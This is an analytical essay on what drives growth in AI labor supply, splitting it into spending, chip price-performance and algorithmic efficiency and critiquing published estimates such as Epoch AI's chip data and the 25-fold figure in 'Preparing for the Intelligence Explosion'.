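# What drives the growth of AI labor supply: spending, cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms

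## How the growth of AI labor splits into three factors

AI labor supply is the amount of work that running AI systems can do in a given period. The usual unit is the human-equivalent worker, which is the amount of AI activity needed to match one person at a given kind of work. The supply grows because companies spend more on chips and data centers each year, each dollar buys more computing, and better software lets a model finish the same task with less computing. These three factors multiply, so moderate growth in each can produce very fast growth in the total. People who agree on the total can still disagree about how much each factor contributes.

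### Labor that grows by investment

An AI workforce grows when someone buys hardware, whereas a human workforce grows through births, migration and schooling, which no budget can speed up by much. A developer first trains an AI model by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, on large amounts of data. Running the trained model to do work is called inference. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a recurring one. Once a company has paid to train a model, it can copy it freely, so each extra AI worker costs only the inference.

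Economists call an input accumulable if reinvested output can increase it. Growth theory treats labor and capital differently largely because machines are accumulable and people are not. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) treat AI workers as accumulable too. In their equation, the yearly change in the number of digital workers equals the money invested in AI divided by the cost of one worker's worth of AI, minus the workers lost to depreciation. To estimate that cost, they took a best guess at the computing rate of a human brain, 10^15 operations per second, and priced it on the hardware of the time. This gave about $15,000 per worker, or $150,000 with a higher guess of 10^16.

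Analysts count computation in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Since chips differ widely in speed, analysts often express a mixed fleet as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

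The number of workers this hardware amounts to is very uncertain. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from converting machine output into human work. Epoch AI put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces roughly 240,000 tokens, so that output would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, and at that rate the same output equals only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing capacity by that of a brain gives around 100,000. This uncertainty affects growth rates much less, because if the conversion rate is wrong by the same factor of ten in two successive years, the error cancels when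 growth is calculated.

### The identity

The three factors fit in one line:

L = S × h / c

L is AI labor. S is spending, the inflation-adjusted dollars put into AI chips and data centers in a year. h is chip price-performance, the computing capacity that each of those dollars buys. c is compute per unit of work, the computation a model needs to finish a given task at a given quality or, summed over a working day, to run one human-equivalent worker. Multiplying S by h gives physical compute, and dividing that by c gives the number of workers. *GATE* does the last step the same way, dividing the runtime compute allocated to a task by the runtime compute one digital worker needs for that task.

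In growth rates the multiplication becomes addition:

growth of L = growth of S + growth of h − growth of c

This version is exact for continuously compounded rates. Since c is falling, its growth rate is negative, and subtracting it raises the total. Algorithmic efficiency refers to gains in software and methods that lower c. Many authors combine those gains with the amount of hardware in a single measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

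The idea is not new. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply and that neither is negligible over meaningful horizons. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave the closest relative of the identity:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is investment in dollars, f_h (hardware price-performance) converts dollars into a compute budget, and f_a (algorithmic efficiency) converts that budget into the performance p of the resulting model. This formula is about model performance from training, while the labor identity is about the amount of work produced by inference.

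The cost of training an image classifier can be used to roughly check the multiplication. Training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of more than 200-fold. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which gives a factor of 4 over the four years. Better algorithms halved the compute needed about every nine months, for a factor of about 40. The product is roughly 160, which is close to the actual fall given that both rates are averages over much longer periods.

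Pilz and colleagues also distinguish two uses of the same progress. A developer can reach last year's performance for less money, or spend the same money and get a better model. The labor identity uses the first, because c is only meaningful at a fixed capability level, meaning a set standard of performance. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, so someone who tracked only the newest models would conclude that AI work was getting more expensive.

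Holding capability fixed leaves out the new tasks that better models can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform at all, from efficiency, its output per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Efficiency gains then work like population growth among AI workers. Tadepalli argues that more workers cannot substitute for more talented ones. If all research labor could be measured on a single scale, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. L therefore counts workers only for tasks AI can already do, and even a thousandfold rise in L on those tasks adds nothing on the others.

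### Dividing the credit

If spending grows 1.7-fold in a year, compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold, and the compute needed per unit of work falls to a third, the supply of AI labor grows 1.7 × 1.5 × 3, or about 7.7-fold. These numbers are illustrative but in line with published estimates. The first two multiply to about 2.5, which matches the yearly growth since 2024 in the computing power of AI chips sold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The threefold efficiency gain matches an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues.

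A factor's log share measures how much of this growth it supplies. It is the logarithm of the factor's own growth divided by the logarithm of total growth. For example, 7.7-fold growth is about 2.9 doublings, of which spending supplies 0.8, cheaper computing 0.6 and efficiency 1.6 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The table compares the log shares with two tempting shortcuts that add percentages.

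| Factor | Growth in a year | Log share | Share from adding 70%, 50% and 200% | Share from adding 70%, 50% and 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.7-fold | 26% | 22% | 37% |
| Compute per dollar | 1.5-fold | 20% | 16% | 27% |
| Compute per unit of work | falls to one third | 54% | 62% | 36% |

A method that gets three times as much from each operation raises efficiency by 200%, which is the same as cutting the compute needed by 67%. Next to 70% growth in spending, efficiency looks like the largest factor by the first measure and slightly smaller than spending by the second. Adding the percentages also gives the wrong total. 70%, 50% and 200% sum to 320%, or 4.2-fold growth, but multiplying the three factors gives 7.7-fold growth. Logarithms avoid both problems because a tripling and a fall to one third have the same size with opposite signs, and the logarithms of the factors add up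 to the logarithm of the total.

A factor's log share doesn't show how much growth depends on that factor, because the factors may affect one another. If spending stopped growing in the example, labor would grow 4.5-fold a year only if the other two factors kept improving at the same rates. In *GATE*, the cost of adding compute rises steeply when investment outpaces the supply chain, so a spending boom partly offsets its own effect by reducing the compute each dollar buys. Larger training runs can also make a model cheaper to run on hard tasks, so some of the fall in c may depend on spending.

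### Stock, flow and idle chips

Spending times price-performance gives the computing capacity bought in one year. The work AI systems do depends on the stock, which is all the compute installed and still running. In *GATE*, the stock gains each year's purchases and loses about 30% a year to wear and obsolescence. As long as purchases grow at a steady rate, the stock settles into a fixed ratio to purchases and grows at the same rate, so the distinction hardly matters. With purchases growing 2.55-fold a year, as in the example, and depreciation of 30%, the stock equals about ten months of buying at the current pace. When the growth of spending changes, the ratio shifts and the identity gives the wrong timing. If buyers added the same amount of computing capacity every year, the stock would keep growing until it equaled about 3.3 years of purchases.

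The distinction also separates hardware progress from software progress. Better chips help only those who buy them, but better software runs on chips already installed, so a threefold fall in c triples the whole fleet's potential output as soon as operators adopt it. Tadepalli considers the extreme case in which physical compute is fixed and efficiency is the only source of new AI workers.

Only part of the stock does paid or useful work at any moment. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used around 44% of them for inference, with the rest going to training and experiments. If OpenAI moved every chip to inference, it would get a one-time increase in labor supply of about 2.3-fold, but it would stop training new models. Utilization, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice, could rise by more, since the same estimate assumed only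 5% to 30% for inference. A fuller version of the identity therefore multiplies the installed stock by the inference share and by utilization before dividing by c. Because neither fraction can exceed 100%, changes in them can affect AI labor a lot over a year or two but add very little to its growth over decades.

Utilization is hard to assign to one factor, because better serving software raises it. An analyst who measures c in operations actually performed should count that improvement separately, but measuring c in peak chip capacity already includes it. Hardware progress is also hard to measure, because memory and the links between chips limit inference too, and a FLOP count leaves them out. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity of AI chips for agentic inference, in which models carry out long multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit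 operations. Anyone who counts only FLOP will therefore credit some of the hardware's improvement to software.

### Counting each gain once

The most serious mistake in this arithmetic is mixing prices with physical quantities. The price of having a model do a task falls when the task needs fewer operations and when each operation gets cheaper. Leaving profit margins aside, the price per task is c / h. The growth of AI labor can therefore be calculated as the growth of physical compute times the fall in compute per task, or as the growth of spending times the fall in price per task. Multiplying the growth of physical compute by the fall in price counts cheaper chips twice, once in the number of operations bought and again in the price of each. In the running example, this error turns 7.7-fold annual growth into 11.5-fold, which makes the estimate more than seven times too high after five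 years.

Prices can also fall because AI companies cut their markups, in which case customers pay less per task but the chips do no more work. To limit this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any hosting company can run, so competition keeps prices near the cost of the hardware. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. What remained of the 5- to 10-fold yearly price decline was a gain of around threefold, which they attribute to algorithms.

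A well-known estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) multiplies 2.5-fold annual growth in physical inference compute by 10-fold annual gains in inference efficiency to get an AI population growing 25-fold a year. The 10-fold figure comes from token prices, which fell from $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model less than three years later. The estimate therefore applies a price decline to a physical quantity. Using the threefold figure instead would give population growth of 7.5-fold a year, though I would not treat this lower number as a straight correction.

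Gundlach and colleagues studied the period from April 2024 to November 2025, and prices may have fallen faster in the technology's first years. MacAskill and Moorhouse have a second argument for the figure of 10. They argue that doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the inference cost of an established capability, and that effective training compute was growing about 10-fold a year. This avoids the double count, but more than half of the growth in effective training compute, in log terms, came from physically larger training runs, which cost money.

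If all three factors kept growing at their present rates, each would account for the same share of logarithmic growth over thirty years as over one, so the disagreement is largely about which rates will last. Those who stress spending argue that it fills data centers and can raise installed compute faster than better chips alone could. Others hold that the fall in compute needed per task already contributes more than spending does, and would continue after budgets stopped rising. A third argument is that spending cannot outgrow the economy over decades, so the long decline in the cost of computing matters most.

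## The case that spending does most of the work

Between 2023 and 2025, yearly spending on AI chips rose about fivefold after inflation, while computing performance per dollar rose about 2.3-fold. Most of the growth in computing capacity therefore came from companies buying far more chips.

### Chip purchases from 2023 to 2025

The best record is Epoch AI's quarterly table of spending on each main type of AI chip and the peak performance per dollar. Spending on the chips alone adds up to about $39 billion for 2023, $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, in 2025 dollars. Epoch AI also reports that performance per dollar rose 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025. The log shares below are calculated from these figures and are not Epoch AI's estimates.

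| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in compute bought | Log share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold | 85% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold | 43% |
| First quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2025 | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 40-fold | 75% |

Spending's share halved from 2024 to 2025 because a new generation of chips arrived. In 2024 about 65% of the money went to Nvidia's H100, which was already on sale in early 2023, and its later variant, the H200. Epoch AI counts the two together, using the H100's price and performance, and a dollar spent on them bought only about 9% more performance than a year before. Anyone who wanted much more compute had to buy many more chips. In 2025 about two thirds of the money went to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which offered roughly 1.7 to 2.3 times as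 much performance per dollar as the H100, so the same budget bought nearly twice as much compute.

Spending's share of a single year's growth therefore depends heavily on whether buyers were switching chip generations that year. Within 2023, quarterly spending quadrupled while average performance per dollar fell by about 2%, so spending accounts for all of the growth. From the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, it accounts for about 52%.

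The three-quarters figure for the whole period is also problematic because the period begins with the rush for chips after ChatGPT's release. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Performance per dollar has grown 49% a year on average since 2023. If that average also holds for the period since 2024, spending accounts for about 56% of the growth in compute in that period.

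A broader measure of spending gives a similar result for 2025. The largest cloud companies raised their capital expenditure, which includes buildings and equipment as well as chips, by about 70% that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. Based on these figures, spending accounts for about 53% of the growth, ten percentage points more than the estimate based on chip purchases alone. The claim that spending explains most of the growth in compute is therefore well supported for 2023 and 2024, but for 2025 it is about as likely to be false as true.

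### OpenAI's build-up

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over several years, and it did so in units of electrical power. Its data centers had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the last one. The conversion relies on the power needs of Nvidia's main chips and servers and on an assumed mix of chip generations for each year. It leaves out the compute that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, which might add about 25%.

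Compute grew 17-fold in two years while power grew 9.5-fold. In log terms, about 80% of the growth in compute came from connecting more power and about 20% from newer chips that do more work per watt.

Power is only a proxy for spending, but dollar figures allow a rough check. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI expected to spend $5.4 billion on computing in 2024. Media reports put its cloud spending in 2025 at $16 billion, about three times as much. Assuming smooth growth between the year-end figures, OpenAI's average compute grew roughly 4.2-fold from 2024 to 2025. On these figures, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute.

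A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, the 1.7 gigawatts that OpenAI added in two years cost about $65 billion, most of it paid by the cloud companies that rent capacity to OpenAI.

OpenAI's growth is a poor guide to the world total, though. Its compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock roughly tripled. The remaining factor of 1.5 came from OpenAI increasing its share of the world's chips. Outbidding other companies for existing capacity moves AI labor between companies without adding to the supply.

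### Longer records

Spending also accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute over a longer period. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, started from the compute used to train leading models, which had doubled every six months for at least a decade. That is four doublings, or a 16-fold increase, every two years. Moore's law, under which chips become about twice as efficient every two years, accounts for one of the four. Korinek attributed the other three, a factor of 8, to spending, which must then have nearly tripled every year.

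Korinek attributed to spending whatever growth Moore's law couldn't explain, rather than measuring spending directly. If AI chips improved faster than general-purpose chips, he overstated spending's share, though probably not by much. Replacing the 41% annual improvement implied by Moore's law with the recent rate of 49% lowers spending's share only to about 71%.

Direct cost data also support the split. In a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware costs doubled, which gives spending a share of about 76%. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year, which gives spending a share of about 78%.

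All of these records cover the largest projects, which can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips and money, as OpenAI did. I expect spending to account for a smaller share of growth in the world's total compute, and the 56% for recent years is consistent with that. The records also mostly cover training, whereas AI labor comes from inference.

### Counting dollars and counting chips

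Dean's forecast divides the growth of compute differently. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, with 1.35-fold a year coming from chip efficiency and 1.65-fold from chip production. He measures efficiency as performance per unit of chip area, so a chip that is faster only because it is bigger doesn't count as more efficient. Production is the total area of AI chips that factories make, and it accounts for about 62% of the growth in log terms.

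It would be easy to read that as spending's share, but the two can differ. Compute equals chip area times performance per area, and it also equals dollars times performance per dollar. The link between the two is the price of chip area:

growth of spending = growth of chip area + growth of price per unit of area

(again with continuously compounded rates). If the price of chip area rises, spending grows faster than production. If it falls, production grows faster.

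In Dean's own projections for 2025, growth in chip area accounts for more of the rise in chip output than growth in spending does, though both figures describe the same chips. Chip output rises 2.2-fold, from 5 million to 11 million H100-equivalents. Chip area grows 1.64-fold, which is 62% of that growth in log terms. Spending on AI data centers grows 1.48-fold, from $270 billion to $400 billion, which is only 50%.

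Computing prices can change for reasons unrelated to chip quality. Dean estimates that in 2024 Google paid about $22,000 per H100-equivalent and Microsoft about $39,000, because Google designs its own chips and avoids most of Nvidia's profit margin. If other companies did the same, compute per dollar would jump without any improvement in chip technology. Scarcity lowers compute per dollar. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026 as supply tightened, so some of the extra spending that year went to higher prices rather than more computing.

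The physical split is more useful for identifying what limits growth. Dean argues that factories could make enough silicon, but that fast memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors would limit production growth to about 1.65-fold a year. He expected capacity for both to double each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 to account for the growing difficulty of manufacturing. More money eases these limits only once it has paid for new production lines. His forecast held up fairly well in its first year. He projected a cumulative 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold around 20 million.

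The dollar split is the right one for working out what happens if budgets stop growing. A flat budget can still buy more chip area when the price of that area falls, and Dean's production factor includes that growth.

### Growing AI labor by investment alone

The accounts so far describe what happened. Erdil and Besiroglu make a stronger theoretical claim, that investment could keep AI labor growing quickly even if chips and software never improved again. In their model, an economy produces output Y from labor L and capital K:

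Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

A is the level of technology, which they hold constant. Labor includes both people and AI systems, on the assumption that AI can already substitute for human workers. Its growth depends on investment:

dL/dt = s × f × Y / c̄ − δ × L

Here s is the fraction of output that the economy saves and invests, f is the fraction of that investment spent on AI, c̄ is the cost of one AI worker, and δ is the depreciation rate. The rest of the investment adds to K. More AI workers produce more output, and part of that output pays for more AI workers. In today's economy this loop is weak, because each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers barely grows. If labor can accumulate too, doubling both capital and labor doubles output, so the loop can continue without diminishing returns.

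In the notation of the labor identity, c̄ is c/h. Holding c̄ constant makes spending the only source of growth.

To find out how fast such an economy would grow, Erdil and Besiroglu set A to match the United States in 2019, with about $20 trillion of output, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. They then chose the value of f that gives the fastest long-run growth, which is 0.7. Ignoring depreciation, the growth rate is about 1,262 × s / c̄^0.7 a year. Growth reaches 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, if

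c̄ ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At their best guess of $15,000 per worker, the economy has to invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country. If hardware loses 30% of its value each year, the required share doubles to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. Delays of a few years between investing and having working hardware could reduce growth to about 60% of the simple estimate.

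This is good evidence that spending can sustain growth by itself, but it doesn't explain the growth of recent years. In the model, AI labor grows about 1.3-fold a year in the long run, far below the 7.7-fold of the running example. Even that growth requires the economy to invest 14% of its output in AI every year (70% of total investment, which is 20% of output). Epoch AI put worldwide capital spending on AI at almost 1% of gross world product in 2026.

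The condition on c̄ means that investment alone is enough only after cheaper chips and more efficient software have made AI workers cheap. At the higher guess of $150,000 per worker, the economy would have to invest all of its output to reach 30% growth, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. It would become likely again if better chips or software lowered c̄.

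They regard constant hardware prices as a conservative assumption, since prices had been halving about every 2.5 years. But their calculation ignores how demand affects prices. An economy that spent 14% of its output on AI hardware could push those prices up, at least until chip production caught up with demand.

### The missing factor

The main objection to the case for spending is that nearly all of this evidence concerns compute, which is only one factor in AI labor. The chip accounts split the growth of S × h between its two factors and leave out c, the compute needed per unit of work. If c is falling, spending accounts for a smaller share of the growth in AI labor than of the growth in compute.

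Korinek multiplies the fourfold yearly growth of training compute by a 2.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency to get tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Spending accounts for 75% of the growth in training compute but only 45% of the growth in effective compute, with algorithms accounting for 40% and chips for 15%. His efficiency figure is for training, so it is only a loose guide to the cost of running AI workers.

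For inference, the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated is a better starting point. The next table adds it to the chip accounts. Their data begin in April 2024, so applying the rate to earlier months assumes it was the same then.

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 46% | 9% | 45% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 22% | 29% | 49% |
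| First quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2025 | 41% | 14% | 45% |

Spending contributes about as much as efficiency in 2024, its best year here, but the least of the three factors in 2025. Over the whole period, it contributes slightly less than efficiency. These shares depend on the estimate that efficiency improves threefold. If it improved only twofold, spending would contribute the most in 2024 and over the whole period, but not in 2025.

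Estimates of how many AI agents a given set of chips could run also show how much c matters. Epoch AI calculated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models. The hardware and spending are the same in both cases. The open models are less capable, so the difference isn't purely an efficiency gain, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that efficiency is improving fast enough for smaller, cheaper models to match today's frontier soon.

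Someone who thinks spending matters most can reply that developers also spend money to find efficiency gains, because they run experiments on large amounts of compute. If so, part of the last column should be credited to spending. If the two are counted separately, spending contributes more than efficiency in any year when budgets grow by a larger factor than the compute needed per task falls. To contribute more than spending, efficiency had to improve more than 3.1-fold in 2024 and more than 1.6-fold in 2025.

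## The case that efficiency gains do most of the work and would outlast spending

A tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model would outpace even the spending boom of 2023 and 2024. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the AI population (the number of models that can run at once at a given level of performance) grows 25-fold a year. The tenfold fall in cost supplies 72% of that growth in log terms, leaving 28% for spending and cheaper chips together. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect efficiency to keep improving after physical limits stop training runs from growing.

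They are mainly interested in scientific research, so they measure AI labor by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. Human research effort grows about 4% a year, and they describe AI research effort as growing at least 600 times faster, a figure that comes from dividing AI's annual growth of 2,400% by 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of roughly 80, because AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years.

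### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of deployed Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019 to get their figure of 2.5-fold yearly growth in inference compute. If developers keep the same split of chips between training and inference, inference compute grows at the same rate as the total. The 2.3-fold estimate leaves out Google's chips and older chips that owners move to inference.

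They get a similar number from sales. Revenue at major AI companies was growing two- to threefold a year. If companies charge a fixed margin over the cost of renting hardware, their spending on inference hardware grows as fast as their revenue. Each dollar also bought about 1.35 times as much computing as the year before, so inference computing would grow between 2.7-fold (2 × 1.35) and about fourfold a year. Growth may have picked up since. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites data that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year, though that covers training as well as inference.

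The evidence for the tenfold efficiency gain is thinner, because it compares just two models. In November 2022 OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that cost $20 per million tokens and scored 64.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. By March 2025 the cloud company Nebius was selling access to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that scores 73%, for 2 cents per million input tokens and 6 cents per million output tokens. Those prices average 4 cents, which gives the 500-fold price fall. Spread over about 2.3 years, the decline is closer to 15-fold a year, so tenfold is a cautious reading of the data.

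The sizes of the two models give a rough idea of how much of the price fall came from using less computation. (This split is calculated from their figures, but they don't make it themselves.) The computation that models of this type need per token is roughly proportional to their number of parameters, which fell 22-fold, from 175 billion to 8 billion. That accounts for half of the 500-fold price fall in log terms, or 3.8-fold a year. Cheaper chips would explain another factor of 2 to 2.5. The remaining factor of about 10 is some mixture of better serving software and lower profit margins, and only the software counts as an efficiency gain. Margins probably did fall, since only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft could sell text-davinci-003, but any hosting company can sell Llama.

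### Chips counted twice

The tenfold figure is a fall in prices, which already reflects cheaper chips, so the 25-fold estimate counts cheaper chips twice. Dividing the price fall by the yearly improvement in chips before multiplying corrects this, another step the paper does not take. With the paper's own sales-based estimate of a 1.35-fold chip improvement, the efficiency gain drops to 7.4-fold a year and the growth of the AI population to 18.5-fold. A chip improvement of 1.3-fold gives about 19-fold growth, and one of 1.5-fold, close to Epoch AI's average since 2023, gives about 17-fold.

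Falling profit margins would lower the growth estimate further. If OpenAI charged twice its costs in 2022 and Nebius now sells at cost, the drop in margins would account for about 1.3-fold of the yearly price fall, and the AI population would grow about 14-fold a year instead of 18.5-fold.

Over ten years, the double count inflates the total about 20-fold, but efficiency is still the largest factor after correcting for it. At 18.5-fold growth, efficiency supplies 69% of the total in log terms, spending 21% and chips 10%. On the price data alone, the case for efficiency would still hold after this correction.

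### Larger training runs and cheaper models

The other support for the tenfold figure is the rule that running costs halve when effective training compute doubles. This rule doesn't depend on prices. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate effective training compute from two trends. Physical training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, although the estimate for 2022 to 2024 has a 90% interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of given performance by a factor of about three each year.

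Larger training runs can reduce the computation needed to produce each token, because a developer can train a small model on more data until it matches a bigger one. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that each technique for trading training compute against inference compute cuts one about tenfold but increases the other by a somewhat larger factor. Developers would therefore need a steady supply of new techniques to keep getting large savings this way.

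Physical compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective training compute in log terms, so some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from spending at an earlier stage. Reassigning that part changes the ranking of the three drivers. Physical training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, training algorithms improve 3-fold and inference compute grows 2.5-fold, which multiply to about 34-fold. Algorithms account for 31% of that growth, again in log terms. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year and spending pays for the rest of the growth in hardware, spending accounts for 52% and chips for 17%. This probably overstates spending's share somewhat, because a developer can also enlarge a training run by moving existing chips to it or running them for longer.

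The rule that doubling effective training compute halves running costs is also more generous than the derivation behind it. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study of a simple board game in which ten times as much computing in training replaced about 15 times as much during play. That would support the rule. For language models they turn to Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who found that developers should scale a model's size and its training data about equally. Training compute is proportional to size times data, so:

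fall in training compute = (fall in running cost)²

An improvement that halves both the model and its data cuts training compute fourfold but running costs only twofold. Doubling runtime efficiency therefore takes a fourfold increase in effective training compute according to the footnote, rather than the twofold increase given in the main text. At that rate, tenfold annual growth in effective training compute lowers running costs only 3.2-fold a year. This is close to the threefold gain Gundlach and colleagues measured and to the 3.8-fold gain implied by the sizes of the two models.

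The next table applies each version to the same 2.5-fold growth in inference compute. Only the first row is MacAskill and Moorhouse's own estimate.

| Basis for the efficiency gain | Efficiency gain per year | Growth of AI population per year | Log share of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token prices | 10-fold | 25-fold | 72% |
| Token prices without the chip gain | 7.4-fold | 18.5-fold | 69% |
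| Effective training compute, fourfold rule | 3.2-fold | 7.9-fold | 56% |
| Training algorithms alone, twofold rule | 3-fold | 7.5-fold | 55% |
| Training algorithms alone, fourfold rule | 1.7-fold | 4.3-fold | 37% |

Efficiency contributes more than spending in every row but the last, where spending supplies 42%. The last two rows matter most for the claim that efficiency would outlast spending, because they exclude gains from larger training runs. They may be too pessimistic, since better serving software can lower running costs even if developers don't change how they train models.

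### How much slowing the argument can take

Forethought, the research organization that published the paper, said in its newsletter that AI labor was growing more than twentyfold a year. It argued that even at half that rate, AI systems could overtake all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade. Halving 25-fold annual growth in log terms gives fivefold growth a year, or about ten-millionfold over ten years. The same calculation gives one- to three-millionfold growth from the corrected rate of 17- to 19-fold, but only about 31,000-fold from 7.9-fold.

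*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the bolder claim that total research effort would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. Whether that holds depends on how growth is measured. Dividing AI's annual growth rate of 2,400% by 100 leaves 24%, well above the 4% for human researchers. Dividing the logarithmic rate by 100 leaves 3.3% a year, which is below the current human rate.

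The argument that efficiency gains would outlast spending starts from physical limits on training runs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before power supply and other constraints stop them, probably well within a decade. They see much more room for better algorithms because, on some measures, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person uses by adulthood. They get this figure by assuming that a future model trained with 10^29 FLOP would match a human, who learns with roughly 10^24. Even if that assumption is right, the gap is in training, and under the fourfold rule, closing it would reduce the computation needed to run a model only about 300-fold.

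The moderate and rapid scenarios cover the decade beginning in 2025, while the conservative and aggressive ones cover the decade beginning at parity, the point where AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do.

| Growth per year | 2025 rate | Moderate | Rapid | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | none | 2-fold |
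| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2-fold | 8-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Inference compute | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | at least 25-fold | at least 12-fold | at least 50-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| Research effort over ten years | – | at least 10^11 | at least 10^17 | about 10^7 | about 10^14 |

The rapid and aggressive scenarios assume that AI systems speed up their own software development, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider roughly as likely as not. All four projections multiply training compute, algorithmic efficiency and inference compute rather than using token prices, so the double counting of chips doesn't affect them. However, they all depend on the twofold rule.

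The conservative scenario is the main test of whether efficiency gains can outlast spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe it in one passage as a ten-billion-fold increase in research capability over ten years. But their table gives fivefold growth a year, which compounds to about ten-million-fold, the figure they use elsewhere in the paper. The ten-billion figure is a thousand times too high and would require tenfold growth every year.

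*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes this as the case in which compute scaling halts, and the LessWrong post announcing the paper says the result would hold even if compute stopped growing completely. In the table, however, only training compute stops growing. Inference compute still doubles every year, a thousandfold increase over the decade, so spending would have to keep growing too. If chip price-performance improves 1.35- to 1.5-fold a year, yearly spending on inference hardware would have to rise 18- to 51-fold over the decade.

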